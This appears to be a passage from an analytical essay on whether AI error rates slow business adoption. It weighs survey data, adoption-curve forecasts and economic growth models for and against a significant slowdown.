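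S&P Global surveyed about 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe. The share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. This measure counts a firm that drops six cheap experiments out of ten the same as one that scraps its only large system. The rise could mean that AI was disappointing more firms, or that firms were starting more experiments and choosing among them more strictly. Respondents named cost, privacy and security as the main obstacles, so there is little sign that unreliable output was the main cause.

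RAND introduced the 80% failure rate with the words "by some estimates" and did not measure it. Its interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail are better evidence. Lack of adequate data was one of five main causes, but interviewees most often blamed leaders who misunderstood or failed to explain what problem the AI was supposed to solve. The interviewees were technical staff, who may be quicker to blame their managers than themselves.

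The forecast from Gartner, which sells advice on data management, has less than a month left to run, and nobody can check it properly. A test would need a list of AI projects, with a record of whether each one's data was judged suitable at the start and whether the organisation later dropped it. The official surveys collect none of this. If people judge the data only after a project has failed, they will tend to call it unsuitable, which would make the forecast true almost by definition. The forecast also doesn't include an abandonment rate for projects with good data. If that rate were 50%, poor data would account for only ten percentage points of the 60%.

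Trying AI can save a firm money even if most of its trials fail. Suppose the insurer runs 20 trials at $50,000 each and abandons 19 of them, a failure rate of 95%. If the last one cuts the cost of 10,000 claims from $220 to $59.40 each, the insurer saves $1.6 million in the first year, more than the $1 million it spent on all 20 trials.

### Why stated reasons mislead

People who use AI complain about its errors, while firms without it mostly say they have no use for it or don't know enough about it. Both can be right, as a hypothetical group of 100 insurers shows. Seventy have never tried AI because they see no use for it. The other 30 try it and all run into errors, which lead ten to give up while 20 carry on. A survey of the 80 non-users would find that errors stopped one in eight. A survey of the 20 users would find that all of them struggle with errors, even though they still use AI.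 Neither survey would show the share that matters for premise 4, which is the one third of insurers trying AI that gave up because of errors.

The American surveys give a rough idea of that share, because firms could answer that AI had not met their expectations. In 2023–24, about one firm without plans to use AI gave this answer for every eight firms that were using it. Among the executives' firms in 2025, about one gave it for every 20 that had invested in AI. These ratios miss firms that were disappointed but planned to try again, and they include disappointments unrelated to errors. They still suggest that few firms had tried AI and given it up.

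Some firms that answer "not applicable" may distrust AI. A manager who has worked out that a system makes too many errors to be tolerable, or has merely heard about a competitor's bad experience, could honestly say that AI is of no use for claims. The surveyor would then record a lack of relevance, although the cause was unreliability. This cannot be true of all such answers, since a barber would have little use for even a perfect language model beyond bookings and advertising. Nobody has measured how many "not applicable" answers reflect distrust.

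Firms may also report problems with errors under other headings. A firm that would have to hire people to check outputs may call AI too expensive, and one that cannot tell good outputs from bad may say that it lacks expertise. Cette and colleagues suspect that cost is underreported in a similar way. Only about 4% of firms in their data cited it, and they think some firms counted the expense of better data, training or legal advice under those headings instead. The surveys therefore probably understate how much errors matter, but nobody knows by how much.

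The number of complaints can also rise while the obstacles shrink. Between 2021 and 2025, both complaints about nearly every obstacle and the use of AI became more common in the EU. A firm can name an obstacle only after it has considered using AI, and far more firms had considered it by 2025.

Users' reasons are not much more dependable. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to TechInformed. Users' ratings of specific tasks may be more informative. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives considered AI most helpful in marketing and product development, and least helpful in areas such as mergers, tax strategy and treasury work. The researchers point to the need for judgment, inside knowledge and personal relationships in those areas, though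 mistakes there are also expensive, which fits the argument about tolerable error rates.

A firm's reason for not using AI one year may no longer apply the next. In the executive survey, 58.5% of firms had invested in AI in 2025 and 85.4% expected to do so in 2026, so at least 65% of those that had not invested planned to start within a year, although 42% of that group had called the technology immature. Many of these first investments would be small, since the median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500. Firms may not carry out their plans, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that American firms had become good at predicting their use of AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21% were.

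## What would count as a significant slowdown

In May 2026, three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, about a fifth of American firms used AI. Whether that is slow depends on four choices: what to measure, what to compare it with, how large a gap matters, and how to tell whether errors caused the gap.

### From 18% to 89%

The AI adoption rate can be 18% or 89%, depending on how it is measured. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms.

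| Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | American firms that used AI in the past two weeks, each firm counted equally | Allen |
| 32% | The same survey, with firms weighted by their number of employees | Bonney and colleagues |
| 41% | American workers who use generative AI for work | Allen |
| 69% | Firms in four countries whose executives report any use of AI | Yotzov and colleagues |
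| 78% | The American firms in that survey | Yotzov and colleagues |
| 89% | Organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function | McKinsey |

The 69% is an average over four countries, so the American 78% is the figure to compare with the Census Bureau's 18%. Part of the gap comes from firm size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 26.6% of jobs, and the 78% gives more weight to large employers. Allen thinks such differences probably explain a considerable share of the gap. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the 18% only to 32%. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, just 37% reported using AI in spring 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

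Differences in the questions and in who answered them probably explain most of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list that included image processing and robotics as well as language models, which may have reminded them of uses they had forgotten. The Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks, and roughly a tenth of its respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

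In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in production and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025. Under the new wording, it was about 18% by the end of the year. The share rose by 159% in manufacturing, from roughly 5% to 12%, but by only 47% in professional services, apparently because many manufacturers used AI in the office but not in production. Joining the two series would therefore show a boom in adoption that comes mostly from the change in wording.

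The share of firms using AI also counts a bank that uses it in every department the same as a barber who uses it to draft one advertisement. Hours of use, or the share of tasks done with AI, come closer to measuring how much work AI does. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found that output had grown more since 2020 in industries and states where more workers reported using AI, but they found no such pattern with the Census Bureau's figures for firms. This is a reason to prefer workers' reports, though it doesn't show that AI caused the growth.

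Spending is a poor measure of a slowdown caused by errors, because errors can increase spending. An insurer that runs its system three times per claim and hires reviewers spends more on AI than one whose system is right the first time. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested $412 billion in 2025, about 1.31% of American output, according to TechInformed. That sum reflects what suppliers expect to sell more than what their customers do with AI.

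### A threshold of two years

A two-year delay is a reasonable threshold for a significant slowdown across a whole economy. A much shorter delay is hard to distinguish from measurement error, since the new Census question alone moved the American figure by at least as much as a year of growth would have. Two years is also a long time for AI. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks that AI can complete will become about a hundred times longer.

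A two-year delay looks different in each measure:

| Measure | Effect of a two-year delay |
|---|---|
| Share of firms | Half of firms use AI two years later than they otherwise would |
| Hours of use | People use AI for about a third of the hours they otherwise would |
| Output | Output is about 1% lower than it otherwise would be |

The second row assumes that hours grow as they did among British executives, from 0.9 to 1.4 a week in about nine months. The third starts from the 1.4% rise in productivity that the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect from AI over three years, and subtracts two years' worth. Both are rough conversions. The threshold is also too coarse for some purposes, since a six-month delay matters if a medical tool saves lives.

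The delay caused by errors is the part that would disappear if the AI made no errors and nothing else changed. By this test, errors caused no delay at the insurer whose lawyers took longer than its engineers, unless the lawyers were worried about errors. Nobody can run this experiment on a whole economy, so the evidence has to come from comparisons, for example between uses that rely on the same model but differ in how much harm an error does.

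### When will half of European firms use AI?

Many technologies spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point and slowly again towards the end. If p is the share of firms using the technology, the odds of use, p/(1 − p), grow by the same percentage every year. With g as the yearly increase in the logarithm of the odds, the number of years until half of firms use it is

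ln[(1 − p)/p] / g.

In the EU, the share of firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The odds rose from 0.088 to 0.25 over those two years, so g is about 0.52. At that rate, half of firms will use AI about 2.7 years after 2025. Halving the growth rate from now on would extend that to about 5.3 years, a delay of about 2.7 years, which is above the threshold.

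Three data points are a weak basis for a forecast. The share of firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, and the same method applied then would have put the halfway point, when half of all firms use AI, almost 90 years away. The 2025 survey also used a wider definition of AI than the earlier ones. If the wider definition accounts for two of the 20 percentage points, the halfway point is 3.3 years after 2025, not 2.7. The curve also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If only 60% ever do, the halfway point is about four years after 2025.

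Eurostat had published no figure for 2026 by early December. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) summarises Eurostat's 2026 report, whose latest figures for firms are for 2025. The faster curve predicts 29.6% for 2026 and the slower one 24.5%, so the next survey should help to choose between them.

The same curve can help test whether errors have already caused a significant slowdown. Suppose errors began to hold firms back in 2023 and continue to do so. If they are delaying the halfway point by two years, about 35% of EU firms would have been using AI in 2025 had it never made mistakes, 15 points more than the actual figure. Those 15 points roughly match the share of medium-sized firms that had considered AI and decided against it for any reason, by the earlier estimate from Eurostat's survey of obstacles. Only 6.5% of medium-sized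 firms cited data problems. If an extra 6.5% of all EU firms had used AI in 2025, the halfway point would come about 1.2 years sooner.

These estimates leave out firms that never considered AI because they had heard that it makes mistakes, and nobody knows how many there are. They also apply the answers of medium-sized firms to small ones.

Differences between countries suggest that other causes can slow adoption by more than the threshold. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, but only 16.4% of Italian ones did. At the EU's rate of growth, Italy is about two and a half years behind Denmark. Firms in both countries can rent the same models, and there is no obvious reason for the models to make more mistakes in Italian than in Danish. Italian firms may do more work in which errors are expensive, but firm size, skills and management are at least as likely to explain the gap.

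### Electricity, firms' plans and what models can do

AI has spread faster than electricity did. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee that factories finished switching to electric power only in the 1940s, about 60 years after Edison's first central generating station. But AI is easier to try, because a firm can test a chatbot in an afternoon without redesigning its building. AI could therefore spread much faster than electricity did and still spread much more slowly than it would without errors.

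Firms' own plans are a stricter baseline. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the share of firms that expected to use AI in six months with the share that did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that use would grow by more than 25% over the next six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. At that pace, use would have reached the expected level about four months late. Use then grew faster than expected for a while, and by late 2025 firms predicted it almost exactly.

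The average gap between predicted and actual AI use was within two percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Two points is also a large miss when only a few percent of firms use AI. The more serious weakness of this baseline is that firms' plans already allow for the problems they expect. A manager who thinks AI will make too many mistakes plans not to use it and then doesn't, so comparing plans with actual use misses this obstacle.

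Firms have been much worse at predicting what AI would do for them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents whose organisations used AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, 14% reported that it had. AI may have been less reliable than they had hoped, or managers may have misjudged how much work would be left for people, as happened at Commonwealth Bank.

Adoption looks slowest when compared with what models can do. The 50% time horizon of the best public models grew up to 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, and no measure of adoption grew nearly as fast. But a 50% horizon describes tasks on which AI fails half the time. If adoption is instead compared with what AI can do reliably enough for a given use, errors no longer count as slowing adoption, because the comparison already excludes tasks on which AI fails too often.

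The gap between these two baselines gives a rough estimate of the delay that errors cause. Under Toby Ord's half-life formula, the wait between 50% and 99% success is about 22 months if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The wait from 50% is about six months for 80% success and 34 months for 99.9%, and it exceeds two years for uses that need a success rate above about 99.3%. This estimate assumes that the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, that nobody checks the output, and that firms would otherwise start using AI as soon as it succeeded half the time. Cheap checks shorten the delay, and it may not matter to a firm that needs two years to reorganise anyway.

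### Many users, few effects

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 44% of organisations that use AI were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating earnings to AI, about the same as the year before. In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. The average gain in productivity was about 0.29%.

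Much of this follows from how little people use AI. The executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, it would add less than 4% to the output of a 40-hour week. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% used it every working day. People may use it so little because it makes errors, but the reason could also be habit or a shortage of tasks for which it is useful.

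McKinsey's respondents are happier with AI in their own work, and 80% say it has made them more productive. METR's first trial with developers gives reason to distrust such impressions. Even real gains may not show up in a firm's accounts. If an analyst finishes a report two days early but the committee that reads it still meets once a month, the firm gains nothing. Repairing workslop can also take up the time that its sender saved.

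Some surveys have found larger effects. TechInformed describes an Atlanta Fed working paper that found gains in labour productivity, which varied by sector. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain so far. If they are right, the small effects to date will look like a normal early stage of adoption.

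McKinsey also gives evidence for two rival explanations. About one organisation in five has limited its use of AI because of operating costs. Separately, 6% of respondents credit AI with significant value and at least 5% of earnings. Nearly three quarters of this group say their organisations have fundamentally redesigned how work is done, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Redesign may produce the earnings, or firms may redesign work only where AI already performs well. The group has only 92 members, and McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns.

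### Marketing before manufacturing

If errors hold AI back, firms should use it most where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. American firms seem to follow this pattern. Among those that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT, according to Bonney and colleagues. They use it least in distribution, production and sourcing. Where workers use generative AI, the most common task by far is writing or editing, at 85%.

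A clumsy sentence in an advertisement does little harm, and somebody usually reads it before customers do, but a wrong order for parts can stop a production line. People also stay involved in most uses, as 66% of the firms that use AI use it only to help with tasks, without replacing any, and only 2% of firms report job losses because of it.

But the pattern would be much the same even if AI never made a mistake. Language models produce text, and sales departments need more text than warehouses do. Many firms that use AI, such as law firms and consultancies, do little production or distribution. A fear of expensive errors also doesn't fit well with the high figure for strategy, unless managers treat the output as advice and decide for themselves.

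In McKinsey's survey, only 3% of all respondents say that their organisations are scaling AI agents in manufacturing, compared with 12% in IT. Some of that difference arises because some organisations have no factories. Yet manufacturing is one of the three functions in which users most often report lower costs. Factories may be avoiding AI that would save them money, or they may deploy it only in the few places where it works very well.

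A better test would compare the use of AI in two similar kinds of work where mistakes are more serious in one than in the other, such as drafting advertisements and drafting contracts. A language model can do both, so the technology alone could hardly explain a large difference in use. The comparison of billing with treatment recommendations in hospitals comes closest to this test.

### Normal technology, superhuman researchers and weak links

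In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They think it can transform the economy, but over decades, as people learn to use it. In a November 2026 essay with Bommasani, they expect organisations to set the pace even as AI improves quickly. Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they want to ask how to make testing faster. They also cite resistance to driverless cars that are already safer than human drivers.

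This view has two parts, one about errors and one about organisations, that need separate tests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) suggests that errors on rare cases may keep AI out of settings that demand very high assurance until at least 2029. Routine unsupervised use of AI in such settings before then, with no rise in accidents, would count against that claim. Organisational change would not be the main constraint if firms handed over whole departments to AI within months of a more reliable model's release. If error rates fell sharply but firms still changed little, that would rule out errors as the main constraint.

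The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their most important evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They argue that the remaining weaknesses should disappear quickly once AI speeds up its own development.

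The estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any overall factor between 1.3 and 3. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own progress in October. In the forecasters' own model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance, so either the speed-up has come faster than the model predicted or the new estimate is too high. The simplest evidence against their forecast would be reaching the end of 2027 without such an AI researcher and without a deliberate slowdown. If the speed-up levelled off, that would count against the forecast sooner.

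These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, but firms could still be slow to use it. An earlier update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), adopted AI companies' revenue as one of its indicators, and revenue depends on what customers buy. If AI that outperformed experts at nearly everything went on sale and executives still used it for only an hour or two a week, it would be hard to blame the low use on the AI's errors.

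The economist Charles Jones applies O-ring reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He expects slow growth until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth hasn't risen.

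The model needs one number, the elasticity of substitution σ, which describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes. Suppose machines perform tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and do so without limit and for free. Output then rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share of costs automated | Rise in output if σ = 0.2 | Rise in output if σ = 0.3 |
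|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the share of software | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% |
| 95% | 112% | 261% |

According to the Conversable Economist, Jones estimates that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19%. The formula gives the same figure with σ at 0.2. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3 and also lets automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If machines across the economy improve at their past rate, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

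Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that even the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios is too slow, because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Several years of American growth well above 3% before 2030 would be evidence against the slower scenario, and growth well above 6% would be evidence against both. If growth is still near 2% in 2030, the faster scenario will have been wrong.

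These growth figures all assume that the automated tasks are free, unlimited and flawless, yet automating half the economy raises output by only 19%. Unreliable systems leave more steps for people to perform, but some work, such as caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia or rewiring an old building, may need people for other reasons.
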